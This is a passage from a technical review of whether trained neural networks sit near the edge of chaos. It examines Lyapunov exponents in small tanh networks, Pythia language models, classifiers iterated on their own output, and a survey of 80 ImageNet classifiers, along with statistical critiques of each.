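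The loss function is a plausible cause, but these data cannot settle the question. Squared error keeps the output near its targets, which is why L·λ saturates on the ridge, while training with cross-entropy can keep enlarging the logits and so raise λ. In ResNet-50 the highest λ rose by 0.07. Over 50 layers, that multiplies Λ by about 33, so a 33-fold increase in the scale of the logits would be enough to produce it without any change in how the earlier layers process images. But the autoencoder's exponents also rose, even though its targets, the pixel values, are bounded, so cross-entropy cannot be the whole explanation.

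Changes in layer size and pooling make λ for a whole network harder to interpret. Average pooling replaces a grid of activities with its mean, which shrinks disturbances whatever the weights are. In a standard ResNet-50 the grid is 7 by 7, so even a disturbance that is equal at every position shrinks to a seventh of its size. The final stage evidently includes trained layers as well as pooling, since its exponent rose from −1.18 before training to −0.32 afterwards and pooling has no weights. Because of this built-in shrinkage, λ = 0 for a whole ResNet-50 doesn't mean that its residual layers keep disturbances the same size. It is easier to interpret λ = 0 in the small tanh networks, which have hidden layers of equal size and no pooling.

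Greater width, like the loss, pushes λ up. If the fit for the centre of the plane also held for much wider networks, going from 50 to 1,600 neurons per layer would add log 32, or 3.5, to L·λ. In a network with 8 layers, that would raise λ by 0.43, enough to move a distribution centred near zero well into the supercritical regime. Vock and Meisel's later digit networks, with 1,600 neurons per layer, did drift into that regime. The near-zero exponents in the networks with 50 neurons per layer may therefore be due more to their width than to anything that training optimizes for.

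Training can change λ even when only the input and output layers are trained, because λ depends on the input to the fixed layers between them. Liu and colleagues placed a 500-variable version of Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere, between two trainable linear layers and used the resulting network to classify digits, keeping the Lorenz 96 equations fixed. At weak forcing the system naturally contracts, but after training they found positive exponents there, because the input layer had learned to start the system in states from which differences grow.

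There is little evidence in this study that expansion improves accuracy. In another test on MNIST, Liu and colleagues put a fixed random network of 500 neurons between trainable input and output layers. Its average accuracy was 98.23% when they set the largest eigenvalue of its weights to 1.8, which makes it expand, and 98.08% at 0.9, which makes it contract. The expanding network also applied its weights twice and the contracting one only once, so the small difference can't be attributed to expansion alone.

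### Language models

Measurements on larger transformers are recent and few. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* is the closest counterpart to the two early studies. It uses public training checkpoints of two Pythia models, one with 70 million parameters and 6 layers, the other with 160 million parameters and 12 layers. At each checkpoint, it estimates λ by power iteration for each layer and for the whole stack, averaging over eight prompts of 16 tokens. It also measures how much each layer stretches disturbances beyond the growth of the activity itself. By this measure, the average exponent per layer rose during training from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger.

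The exponent of the whole stack moved much less:

| Model | λ before training | λ after training | Λ before | Λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (6 layers) | 0.87 | about 1.1 | about 190 | about 740 |
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 0.45 | 0.58 | about 220 | about 1,050 |

In the smaller model, λ had settled by step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training, while the exponents of the separate layers were still rising at the end. The loss of alignment between layers explains the difference. The product of the layers' largest singular values rose from about 2,400 before training to about 100 million by the end, but the true Λ rose only about fourfold.

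Both models are supercritical before and after training, and training moves them away from λ = 0, though not far. Total stretching is similar in the two models despite their different depths, which resembles the plateau in L·λ on the ridges. But the totals were already similar before training, so the demands of the task can't be the main reason. The evidence is also limited to two small models and eight short prompts.

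For models with billions of parameters, there don't seem to be published values of λ for a single pass before and after training. The Pythia study lists the extension to models above a billion parameters as an open problem. Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for models of this size, but they report how the stretching is distributed over directions instead of λ. Their measure, the effective rank, is the equivalent number of equally stretched directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together, out of 4,096 directions.

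For OLMo 3 7B, the untrained network was also available. The effective rank for the full stack fell from about 326 before training to about 42 at the end of pretraining. Training therefore concentrates the stretching in fewer directions, much as the second singular value shrinks in the small tanh networks. The calculation passes each token through each layer separately, so it omits disturbances that spread between tokens through attention.

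*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) provides similar evidence for GPT-2, an older language model. Across its four sizes, the Jacobians of the trained models were 5 to 12 times further from orthogonal than those of randomly initialised ones. The measure ignores overall scale, so a Jacobian that multiplied every disturbance by 100 would count as perfectly orthogonal. It can therefore detect uneven stretching but can't show whether a model's λ is above or below 0.

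A language model's Jacobian J varies with the text, so averaging J over contexts can be misleading. If a single layer's J doubles a disturbance in one context and doubles it with the opposite sign in another, the average J is zero, although λ = log 2 in both contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows for four open models that the singular values of the averaged Jacobian can be very different from those of the individual Jacobians. Averaging λ instead of J avoids this problem.

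Model size is also a practical obstacle. *Neural ODE Transformers* (2025), which treats depth as continuous, says that computing the exponents of its whole model may be infeasible, and instead measures how sensitive the prediction is to individual tokens. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports a maximum exponent of 0.196 for a trained language model, which it interprets as mildly chaotic. But this exponent describes the model's repeated application of self-attention, so it can't be compared with the single-pass values for Pythia or BERT-mini.

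## Running a trained network on its own output

A single pass is too short to show whether a network is chaotic in the strict sense. In *Optimal Machine Intelligence Near the Edge of Chaos*, Feng and Lai (2019) therefore fed an image classifier its own output for hundreds of passes. In 2020 they revised the paper with Lin Zhang and added a formula for the critical point.

### Closing the loop

A network can take its own output as input only if the two have the same size. A Fashion-MNIST image has 784 pixels, but a classifier for the dataset has ten outputs. Feng and Lai therefore gave the last hidden layer 784 neurons and removed the output layer after training. The remaining layers compute a function f that takes 784 numbers and returns 784.

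The CIFAR10 experiments used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. These needed an extra block at the end to rearrange the activities into the shape of a colour image. The block barely affected accuracy. ResNet-20, a residual network with 20 layers, reached 89.0% with the block and 88.9% without it. DenseNet-16, in which layers also receive the activities of earlier layers directly, reached 88.5% with it and 88.4% without it.

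Next they iterated f from a test image and from a copy with a little random noise. If the two runs end in the same state, the network is in the ordered phase, and if they stay apart without settling, it is chaotic. The growth rate of the gap per pass through the whole network is an asymptotic exponent, written γ here to distinguish it from the single-pass λ. It is not divided by the number of layers.

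In the 2019 paper, a ReLU network with two hidden layers showed all the possible outcomes at different stages of training. Before training, every image shrank to zero. After 4 epochs (passes through the training data), the length of the activity vector cycled through four values. After 9 epochs it varied irregularly within a bounded range, and after 12 it grew without limit, which is possible because ReLU has no upper bound.

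### The condition for the edge of chaos

The formula in the revised paper comes from asking whether a small spread in the long-run activities can sustain itself. Suppose that after many passes the activity of neuron i fluctuates around its mean by a small amount u_i. To a first approximation, the next pass turns these fluctuations into

u_i(next) = Σ_j J_ij u_j

where J is the Jacobian of f at the average long-run state, not at an image. Let s_j² be the variance of u_j. If the fluctuations of different neurons are uncorrelated, the cross terms average out and

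s_i²(next) = Σ_j J_ij² s_j²

With many neurons, each s_j² can give way to the average variance s². Averaging over i then gives

s²(next) = (‖J‖² / N) × s²

where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm of J. The spread dies out if ‖J‖/√N is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so the edge of chaos is at ‖J‖/√N = 1. In a random tanh layer without thresholds, small activities make J nearly equal to the weight matrix, ‖J‖²/N is the weight variance V, and the condition becomes V = 1, as in mean-field theory.

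Training can break the assumption that the Jacobian's entries are uncorrelated. A 784 × 784 Jacobian whose entries are independent random numbers of variance 0.5/784 has a normalised norm of 0.707, so disturbances die out. Adding a coordinated pattern that multiplies disturbances in a single direction by −3 raises the norm only to 0.715, which still indicates order, but a disturbance in that direction triples in size with every pass.

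Feng and Lai found a pattern of this kind in the weights of their trained fully connected layers. Before training, the eigenvalues of the weight matrix filled a circle of radius 1. During training, one real eigenvalue separated from the rest and became increasingly negative. Together with ReLU, this eigenvalue made the activity oscillate around an equilibrium, while the other eigenvalues spread out and pushed the activity to grow. An outlying eigenvalue in the weights is a good reason to check the norm against another method, though it doesn't prove that the norm gives the wrong answer, because J also depends on the slopes of ReLU.

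### Three estimates of the asymptotic exponent

Feng and colleagues estimated γ in three ways:

- **Jacobian norm.** They ran 100 images for 500 passes, computed ‖J‖/√N at the last pass for each, and took the logarithm of the geometric mean. This assumes that nearly all images end up on the same attractor, the set of states to which the system settles, so that many images can stand in for many passes of one image.
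- **Product of Jacobians.** They ran one image for 200 passes, multiplied the Jacobians of the last 100, and took the largest eigenvalue, which rounding errors made unreliable.
- **Distance between two runs.** They ran 100 images and slightly shifted copies for 500 passes and computed the growth rate from the final distance. They used this method for most of the very deep networks.

The three estimates gave similar curves for the small fully connected and convolutional networks. For the DenseNet, the Jacobian norm indicated slight stability, which differed a little from what plots of the long-run states showed, perhaps because the network's weights are correlated.

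Two runs can't end up further apart than the size of the attractor. Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* that a weakly chaotic system with a large attractor can give a larger distance than a strongly chaotic one with a small attractor. For a shift a millionth the size of the attractor, the earlier ceiling on the measured growth rate was about 0.028 per pass. With the same shift and an attractor a hundred times smaller, the ceiling falls to about 0.018, whatever the true growth rate. The 2019 paper took the shrinking attractors of the residual network and DenseNet as a sign that training was moving them closer to the edge of chaos. By the standard of the 2026 review, shrinkage alone doesn't show this.

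### What happened during training

The fully connected network in the revised paper had hidden layers of 100 and 784 neurons. It crossed the edge of chaos from the ordered phase to the chaotic phase, and its loss on test images was lowest at epoch 7, near the crossing. In the 2019 version, where both hidden layers had 784 neurons, the lowest loss came near epoch 8, also close to γ = 0. A plain convolutional network on CIFAR10 made the same transition and did best at epoch 5. With dropout, the convolutional network in the 2019 paper stayed near the edge as it improved.

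The residual network and DenseNet started on the chaotic side, because they used a different initialisation, and moved toward the edge of chaos as their accuracy rose. In the later epochs of ResNet-20's training, the normalised Jacobian norm fluctuated around 1. This is better evidence than the shrinking attractors, because the norm doesn't depend directly on how far apart two runs end up.

| Network | Path during training | Test accuracy |
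|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 and 784 neurons | Ordered, then chaotic | 89.0% |
| ResNet-20 | Chaotic, then near the edge | 89.0% |
| DenseNet-16 | Chaotic, then near the edge | 88.5% |
| DenseNet-40 | Stayed chaotic | 92.0% |
| DenseNet-40 with weight decay and dropout | Moved to the edge | 91.9% |

DenseNet-40 remained chaotic even after long training, until Feng and colleagues added dropout of 0.2 and weight decay of 10⁻⁴, a penalty that shrinks every weight a little at each update. These changes brought the network to the edge of chaos and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. But test accuracy did not rise, so the gap narrowed only because the network fitted its training images less well. The chaotic version was the most accurate network in the study, though only by a tenth of a percentage point. A single pair of results can't show that chaos helps, but this one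 is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy peaks at the edge.

### Weight decay as a pull toward order

If the best networks are near the edge of chaos, it would be useful to choose training settings that bring a network to the edge and no further. Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (2021), using a network with a single hidden layer of 784 tanh neurons. Feeding this layer's output back into it gives essentially the random recurrent network that Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers analysed in 1988, so the boundary of chaos is known from theory. Zhang and colleagues took it from the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, in which every magnetic atom interacts with every other with a random strength. The weights correspond to the interactions, and the chaotic phase corresponds to a spin glass, a state in which the atoms freeze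 in disordered directions.

The network started at V = 0.25, where each pass roughly halves a small disturbance. As training went on, V grew in proportion to the number of epochs, at a rate proportional to

E = learning rate / ((1 − momentum) × batch size)

The learning rate is the size of each update, and the batch size is the number of images used to compute it. Momentum is the fraction of the previous update that gradient descent repeats in the next one, so a gradient eventually moves the weights by 1/(1 − momentum) times its immediate effect. The test loss was lowest when V was near 1. Growth of V in proportion to E suggests that the gradient pushes the weights steadily outward. If the updates were pure random noise, V would grow in proportion to E².

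The right amount of weight decay follows from a balance. Let k be its strength and n the number of training images.

1. Weight decay adds 2k times each weight to that weight's gradient. Including momentum, one update therefore shrinks every weight by a fraction 2k × learning rate / (1 − momentum).
2. V depends on the square of the weights, so it shrinks by twice that fraction.
3. An epoch has n / batch size updates, so V loses 4knE × V per epoch.
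4. If training adds aE to V per epoch, where a is a constant measured in the ordered phase, growth and shrinkage balance at V = 1 when k = a/(4n).

E cancels, so one value of k should work for any learning rate, momentum or batch size, as long as the growth law holds. Feng's 2024 talk, *Asymptotic Edge of Chaos as Guiding Principle for Neural Network Training*, gave the predicted value as about 5 × 10⁻⁵. In the experiment, however, a decay of 9 × 10⁻⁵ brought the network to the edge and gave the best accuracy. By the formula, that much decay should have stopped V at about 0.56, well inside the ordered phase. So either the weights grew nearly twice as fast near the edge as they did earlier, or the formula leaves out an effect of similar size.

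Predicting the best weight decay to within a factor of two is decent, since practitioners normally search for it across several orders of magnitude. But this only weakly supports the theory, because an intermediate value usually works best anyway, as too little decay lets a network overfit and too much keeps it from learning. Showing that the edge of chaos matters would require the best decay to vary with the predicted one across many networks and datasets.

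### Why should the long run matter?

In use, a classifier processes each image once, and the remaining 499 passes are only for the measurement. Feng and colleagues therefore need to explain why behaviour over hundreds of passes should affect accuracy after one, and their explanation concerns information.

Feng and colleagues illustrated the idea with the logistic map, x → r·x(1 − x), a standard example of a simple rule that becomes chaotic. For small r, repeated application leads to a single value. As r increases, the values settle into a cycle of two, then four, then eight, and at r ≈ 3.57 chaos begins. They stacked 20 copies of the map to imitate a deep network, fed the output back in for ten passes, and measured the mutual information between input and output, which is how much can be learned about one from the other. A cycle of length C can sort inputs into C groups, so it carries up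 to log C of information. This limit is greatest just before chaos begins. In the chaotic phase, differences in the input too small to measure produce large differences in the output, and information is lost. The 2019 paper explains overfitting similarly, as learning that relies on unstable states.

With 4 million random inputs, the mutual information peaked near r = 3.57, but it also peaked at r = 3, where a single value gives way to a cycle of two, well before chaos begins. The peak at r = 3 occurs because the system settles so slowly there that the output still carries traces of the input after ten passes. In the 2019 version, which used 100 copies of the map, the mutual information was similar at r = 3.45 and r = 3.57.

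The argument also transfers poorly to real networks. Feng and colleagues note that cycles occur only in an extremely narrow range of settings when there are many neurons. Outside that range, an ordered network settles into one state whatever the image, so its long-run output carries no information about the image. Zhang and colleagues checked that the long-run state in their network doesn't depend on the input. Yet classifiers in the ordered phase learn well, because a single pass leaves the images distinguishable. In the toy network, the information after one pass tracked the information after ten, but one pass there applies the same map 20 times, whereas a classifier with two hidden layers applies two different sets of weights once each.

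Preserving more information doesn't necessarily make a classifier better. Choosing among ten classes takes only 3.3 bits, and part of a classifier's job is to discard the rest. A network that copied its input exactly would preserve all the information and be at the edge of chaos (‖J‖/√N = 1), but it would do nothing to separate the classes.

The match between neurons and pixels is also arbitrary. The first neuron of the last hidden layer feeds the first pixel on the next pass only because they have the same index. The two-layer network with swapped directions, described earlier, has the Jacobian [[0, 0.25], [2, 0]], and two passes halve any disturbance. If its two output neurons change places, the Jacobian becomes diag(2, 0.25), and a disturbance in the first direction doubles on every pass. If the weights of the classifier that reads these neurons are swapped to match, its answers don't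 change. ‖J‖/√N is 1.43 in both cases, so by this measure both networks are chaotic, although the first is stable.

The scale of the last hidden layer is just as arbitrary. In a ReLU network, rescaling that layer changes both σ and γ but none of the answers. Doubling the weights into it adds log 2, or 0.69, to γ if the network has no thresholds. This can make an ordered network unstable without changing its accuracy, so the value of γ can't by itself cause good or bad performance. It can still be a useful marker, because researchers use similar starting weights and training methods, and under those conditions γ mostly reflects how large the weights have become. If J behaves like a large random matrix, renumbering the neurons makes little difference, and γ is close to the growth rate of a typical disturbance in one pass, measured at an unusual input.

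Reservoir computers are a fairer test of the information argument because they run in a loop when in use. They are recurrent networks whose random internal connections stay fixed while only the output layer is trained. In *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers*, Carroll (2019) simulated several and found that performance at the edge of chaos was sometimes the best and sometimes poor. *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?* (Carroll, 2020) gives two examples whose computational capacity fell as they approached the edge. In one, the reservoir's state stopped following its input reliably, and in the other, the reservoir was a poor match for the task. Jalan and colleagues add that the reservoir's entropy, a measure of the variety of its states, peaks near the edge, but prediction accuracy need not peak there.

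### Does early stopping explain the coincidence?

Practitioners often stop training when the test loss stops falling, because after that the network begins to memorise its training data. An unregularised network starts with small weights that grow during training, so it will often cross from order to chaos. Its test loss will also reach a minimum at some point. If growing weights cause both, the two events could occur close together without one causing the other.

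The best evidence that they are more than loosely related comes from a recurrent network. In *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions* (2025; published in *Physica A* in 2026), Wei, Xu and colleagues in Feng's group trained a Long Short-Term Memory network with 60 units to classify film reviews, running 1,000 epochs without regularisation. After each epoch they fed 500 reviews through the network, shifted its state slightly, and let it run for about 1,100 more steps with no input.

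The network first became chaotic at epoch 114, which was also when its test loss was lowest. In two more runs from different random initializations, test loss was lowest at epochs 120 and 190, again at the first transition to chaos. A common cause would also produce this pattern, even if neither event caused the other.

After about epoch 450, the test loss went through long cycles, climbing as the network became more chaotic and dropping within a single epoch, usually when the network returned to order or jumped between chaotic states. The loss at these later transitions was only a local minimum. Wei and colleagues conclude that only the first edge of chaos is the best place to stop training, whereas the 2020 paper treated the edge in general as optimal. They compare the network to simple maps like the logistic map, where the first approach to chaos is the most gradual, and suggest that this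 gives training the most time near the edge. They call this explanation plausible rather than established.

Two of their other results support the early-stopping account. The swings in loss barely changed the accuracy, which suggests that the network was mainly becoming more confident in answers that were already wrong. Larger weights tend to have that effect under cross-entropy, whether or not the network is chaotic. Ten runs of a small network with a low learning rate also showed no cycles, because such networks mostly stayed in the ordered phase, and a network that never reaches the edge of chaos has its best epoch elsewhere.

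Label noise also helps separate learning from memorising. In an experiment reported in Feng's 2024 talk, all the training labels were shuffled, leaving only noise to learn. The network did not fit the labels in the ordered phase and fitted them better as it became more chaotic. With 20% of the labels shuffled, a network held at the edge of chaos avoided fitting the wrong ones and had the best test accuracy. Lai, summarising the 2024 journal article on this work, presents holding the network at the edge as a simple way to handle noisy labels without further treatment. The results fit the idea that the edge marks the onset of memorisation, but early stopping and ordinary weight decay also limit memorisation. Rescaling the hidden layer of a ReLU network, as above, would move the edge to a different epoch without changing the epoch of lowest loss.

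All the published tests of γ on feedforward classifiers seem to come from Feng's group. Vock and Meisel, working independently, used the single-pass λ and found that ordinary cross-entropy training left their networks supercritical and that accuracy was highest when an extra loss term brought λ to zero. This supports a related claim, but λ and γ can have opposite signs in the same network. Wei and colleagues report that similar analyses of fully connected and convolutional networks had shown no clear repeated descents, so the repeated descents in the recurrent network may depend on the task or the design.

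Extending the weight-decay method to larger models is an open problem. The method works for a single tanh layer because theory gives a formula for the boundary. Feng expects no such formula for complex networks such as large language models, and suggests engineering methods that keep them near the boundary during training.

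## Eighty image classifiers compared

The experiments so far followed a few networks through training. In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel compared 80 trained image classifiers to see whether the more accurate ones are closer to the critical point. The classifiers are well-known designs with trained weights from TorchVision, PyTorch's image library. All were trained on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy is the percentage of 50,000 other photographs for which the class with the largest logit is correct.

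Vock and Meisel compared accuracy with five other numbers for each classifier:

- Λ, the largest singular value of J, with J running from the pixels to the logits
- λ, the logarithm of Λ divided by the number of modules
- Σ, the distance of the branching parameter from 1, using the average absolute value as the measure of activity
- p, the number of trainable parameters (weights and thresholds)
- m, the number of modules

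The paper lists 76 of the models by name, in 20 families of related designs. Its statistics refer to 21 families, and the missing one is probably Swin Transformer V2, which the paper cites but does not list. The RegNet, EfficientNet and VGG families account for 30 of the 76.

Vock and Meisel posted the survey as a preprint in July 2025 and presented a short version that month as a conference poster, *Critical dynamics improve performance in deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025). They were still citing the survey as a preprint in August 2026. Nobody else seems to have repeated it, although the classifiers' weights are public.

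### The trend over ten years

The listed designs date from 2012 to 2022. Vock and Meisel measured the trends with rank correlations, which are 1 if two quantities rank the models in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Release year had a rank correlation of 0.72 with accuracy, −0.46 with λ, and −0.37 with Σ. Both λ and Σ fell by more than a factor of ten over the period.

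Every model had a positive λ. The designs started far above the critical point and moved closer to it over time, but none reached it.

Vock and Meisel think that designers moved networks toward the critical point without knowing it. Batch normalisation, layer normalisation, better starting weights and residual connections all keep signals at a stable size, and each spread because it made networks easier to train. This is a reasonable explanation of why Λ might fall, but the survey can't test it directly because newer designs differ from older ones in many ways at once.

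The trend also rests on fewer than 80 independent data points, because all the models in a family share a release year and the listed families cover only nine different years. With 80 independent models, a correlation as strong as the one for Σ would arise by chance about 0.06% of the time, and one as strong as that for λ about 0.001%. If each of the 21 families counted once and the correlations stayed the same, those chances would be about 10% and 4%. The actual chances are probably somewhere in between, since models within a family differ.

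The release year is the year a design first appeared, which can be long before its weights were trained. A ResNet from 2015 with weights from 2021 counts as a 2015 model. TorchVision also offers only designs successful enough that people wanted them, so the survey has no failed networks to compare with the successful ones.

### How much of the accuracy do λ and Σ explain?

Vock and Meisel next set the release year aside and predicted accuracy from the other measurements. They used linear mixed-effects models, which are ordinary linear regressions with an extra term for each family. The extra term raises or lowers the predicted accuracy of the whole family by the same amount. With four predictors (λ, Σ, p and m) there are 15 possible combinations, and they fitted all of them. The full version came out as roughly

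accuracy = 76.5 − 2.7λ − 2.1Σ + 1.6p + 1.6m + family term + error

The predictors appear to be standardized. If so, a model whose λ is one standard deviation below average is 2.7 percentage points more accurate than an otherwise similar model with average λ.

The marginal R² of a fit is the share of the variance in accuracy that the predictors explain without the family terms.

| Predictors | Marginal R² |
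|---|---|
| p | 7% |
| m | 20% |
| p and m | 16% |
| Σ | 30% |
| λ | 32% |
| λ and Σ | 51% |
| λ, Σ and p | 55% |
| λ, Σ and m | 59% |
| All four | 61% |

The two criticality measures explain far more of the variance than the two size measures, and adding the size measures raises the total by only ten percentage points. The fit with all four measures was also the best by two standard criteria that penalise extra predictors. Vock and Meisel conclude that criticality predicts performance independently of size.

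These percentages depend heavily on how the fit divides the variance between predictors and families. In the full fit, the predictors account for 61% of the variance, the family terms for 26%, and error for 13%. When p is the only predictor, the family terms account for at least 74%. Adding p to a fit with m alone lowers the predictors' share from 20% to 16%, because the fit then attributes some of the variance to the family terms instead. In an ordinary regression, adding a predictor never lowers the variance explained.

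A predictor therefore gets a high marginal R² mainly by ranking the families correctly. Parameter count ranks them badly. VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters and ResNet-50 has about 25 million, yet ResNet-50 is more accurate. Within a family, parameter count predicts accuracy very well. For example, the accuracy of the RegNet Y models, trained with TorchVision's newer recipe, rises with each increase in size, from 75.8% for the smallest to 83.4% for the largest one listed. In the full fit, the coefficient of p is the most certain of the four, at 4.4 standard errors from zero, compared with 3.8 for λ, 3.3 for Σ and 2.8 for m.

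The fit may also understate the effect of model size, because p appears from the formula to be the plain number of parameters. Going from 25 to 50 million would then count the same as going from 600 to 625 million. Accuracy usually follows the logarithm of size much more closely, so a fit with log p might attribute more of the differences in accuracy to size.

The table mostly shows that families with low λ and Σ tend to be accurate. But families also differ in age, activation function, normalisation and training method, and any of these could explain the pattern. With only 21 families, these effects can hardly be separated statistically. This shows in the fit's degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent comparisons behind a coefficient), which are 68 for p, 56 for λ and only 27 for Σ.

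### Dividing by the number of modules

Because λ is log Λ divided by the number of modules m, a model can look more critical just by having more modules. If all 80 models had the same Λ, those with more modules would have a lower λ. Since these models also tend to be more accurate, λ would still correlate negatively with accuracy.

Vock and Meisel therefore checked Λ directly. It too was significantly lower in the more accurate models, so the module count can't explain the whole relationship. Λ was also slightly lower in models with more modules (a rank correlation of −0.25), whereas it would be higher if every extra module added stretching. This is evidence that the larger designs control their total stretching.

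The check doesn't cover the mixed-effects analysis, however, because none of the 15 fits uses Λ. Adding m as a predictor only partly corrects for the division by m in λ, since subtracting a multiple of m doesn't undo a division. It does shrink the coefficient of λ, from −4.17 with λ alone to −3.01 with m included. Replacing λ with log Λ in all the fits would show how much of the 32% comes from the division.

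### The same designs with a new training recipe

The strongest part of the survey compares old and new weights for the same design. TorchVision released a new training recipe in October 2021 and now offers both sets of weights for many designs. Both versions have the same number of modules, so any change in λ comes from Λ.

| Measure | Median change, new minus old | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
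| Accuracy (percentage points) | +2.81 | 1.13 |
| Σ | −0.0995 | 0.457 |
| Λ | −0.27 | 17.7 |

The interquartile range of the change in Λ, which is the width of the middle half of the results, is more than 60 times the median change. In at least half of the models, Λ fell by less than about 0.3 or rose, while in roughly a quarter it probably fell by 17 or more. Λ still fell more consistently than chance would produce, according to a statistical test, which gave a weaker result for Σ (p ≈ 0.02). Accuracy improved in every pair, including those in which Λ hardly changed.

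The number of pairs is a little unclear. Vock and Meisel list 23, but the median gain of those pairs is 2.66 points instead of the reported 2.81. Their p-value for accuracy, 7.45 × 10⁻⁹, is what their test gives when all of 28 pairs improve, so the comparison probably included five more pairs. Of the 23 listed, 14 are RegNets, seven are ResNets or close variants, and none is a transformer.

The new recipe changes about a dozen things at once. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) breaks down ResNet-50's improvement in accuracy from 76.13% to 80.86%.

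| Change, in the order of adding it | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Larger batches and a new learning-rate schedule | 0.36 |
| Random distortions of the training images | 0.31 |
| 600 passes through the data instead of 90 | 1.80 |
| Erasing random patches of images | 0.19 |
| Label smoothing | 0.32 |
| Mixup | 0.12 |
| CutMix | 0.28 |
| Weaker weight decay, and none on normalisation layers | 0.53 |
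| Smaller training images | 0.16 |
| Averaging the weights over the course of training | 0.25 |
| Resizing test images differently | 0.22 |
| Several distorted copies of each image per batch | 0.18 |

PyTorch warns that this tidy sequence oversimplifies the actual search, and that the gain from longer training depends on the other changes.

Label smoothing, mixup and CutMix probably all reduce Λ, for reasons that have little to do with how activity passes through the hidden layers.

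### Label smoothing limits the logits

Ordinary cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit grows. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced label smoothing to stop the largest logit from growing far above the rest. Label smoothing changes the target so that the correct class gets a probability of, say, 0.9 and the other classes share the remaining 0.1.

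The best logits are then finite. For K classes and a smoothing of ε, the correct logit should exceed the others by

log((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε)

With 1,000 classes and TorchVision's setting of ε = 0.1, this gap is log(8,991), or about 9.1. Measurements match the theory reasonably well. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared two versions of a modified ResNet-50, one trained with label smoothing and one without, on the ImageNet validation images. With label smoothing, the gap between the largest logit and the average of the others centred on 9.1 and had fewer extreme values.

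Smaller logits lower both Λ and σ. Smoothing also pulls images of one class closer together, which should further reduce the stretching around a typical image.

Σ is harder to interpret when the logits are small. Suppose the correct logit is 9.1 above the other 999, which are all equal, and the logits average zero. Their average absolute value is about 0.018. Pixels rescaled in the usual way have an average absolute value of around 0.8, so σ ≈ 0.02 and Σ ≈ 0.98. Real logits vary much more, so σ in a real model will be larger, but the example shows that smoothing can push σ well below 1. Σ is unsigned, so it does not show whether σ is above or below 1. The finding that all 80 models are supercritical therefore depends on λ.

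Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog is labeled 70% cat and 30% dog. This trains the network to change its output steadily along the line between two images instead of abruptly. *On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that mixup acts as a combination of known methods, including label smoothing and a reduction in the network's Lipschitz constant. This constant is the steepest rate at which the network's output can change with its input, and it is an upper limit on Λ. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match, so it also softens the targets.

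For ResNet-50, these three methods together contributed 0.71 of the 4.73 points. The longer training contributed more than twice as much. Quite possibly, then, one set of changes produced most of the fall in Λ and a different set produced most of the gain in accuracy. The recipe also uses weight decay that is five times weaker, which could work in the opposite direction by letting the last layer's weights grow.

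The fall in Λ may still be relevant to the gain. So far the comparison covers only the start and end of the steps in the table. Measuring Λ after each step would show whether Λ and the gain change together, and so would retraining with the new recipe but without label smoothing, mixup and CutMix.

Training methods may also account for part of the trend over the decade. Label smoothing began with the Inception family, and recent designs such as Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt are normally trained with label smoothing, mixup and CutMix. These methods would tend to give newer models smaller logits than AlexNet or VGG even if signals travelled through the layers no better.

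### Criticality or just lower sensitivity?

Λ measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the image, and researchers had linked sensitivity to accuracy before anyone applied the idea of criticality to these models. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the norm of the input-output Jacobian can predict how well image classifiers do on new images in many settings, and that it was informative even for single test images. The paper's explanation, which does not require a critical point, is that a network that memorises its training images tends to change its output sharply to fit each one, while the output of a network that has found a general rule can change more smoothly.

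Other quantities also track accuracy across published models. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) used only the weights of pretrained ImageNet classifiers to compute the average log Frobenius norm of the weight matrices and a power-law exponent describing how the eigenvalues of each matrix spread out. Across the main series of models, accuracy rose roughly linearly as either number fell. In a wider collection, the exponent failed to track accuracy for only three designs.

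The correlations of λ and Σ with accuracy across the 80 models are real, but they don't show that criticality is the cause. Published classifiers improved steadily for ten years, and anything else that changed steadily over those years will also correlate with accuracy. Better regularisation alone could have lowered the Jacobian, the weight norms and the error rate together.

The value of λ also can't be the cause by itself, because rescaling a trained model's logits can bring its average λ to exactly zero without changing any of its answers. If closeness to the critical point matters, it must matter during training or through an internal property of the network that correlates with λ.

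### No models below the critical point

The sensitivity and criticality explanations predict different accuracies below λ = 0. If accuracy depends on criticality, it should peak at λ = 0 and fall on either side. If it depends on low sensitivity, it should keep improving as λ falls, until the network becomes too insensitive to tell the classes apart. There must be such a limit, because a network with Λ = 0 gives nearly the same output for every image, but there is no obvious reason for it to be at Λ = 1.

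A rough calculation suggests that the limit could be much lower. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. After the usual rescaling, each has a standard deviation of about 1, so two unrelated photographs are about √(2 × 150,528) ≈ 550 apart. With label smoothing, the ideal logits for photographs of different classes differ by 9.1 in two entries, so the outputs are 9.1 × √2 ≈ 12.9 apart. On average, the network has to stretch the line between the photographs by a factor of only 12.9/550, or 0.023. A factor of 1 would be necessary only if photographs of different classes were within 12.9 of each other, or about two brightness levels out of 255 in every colour value.

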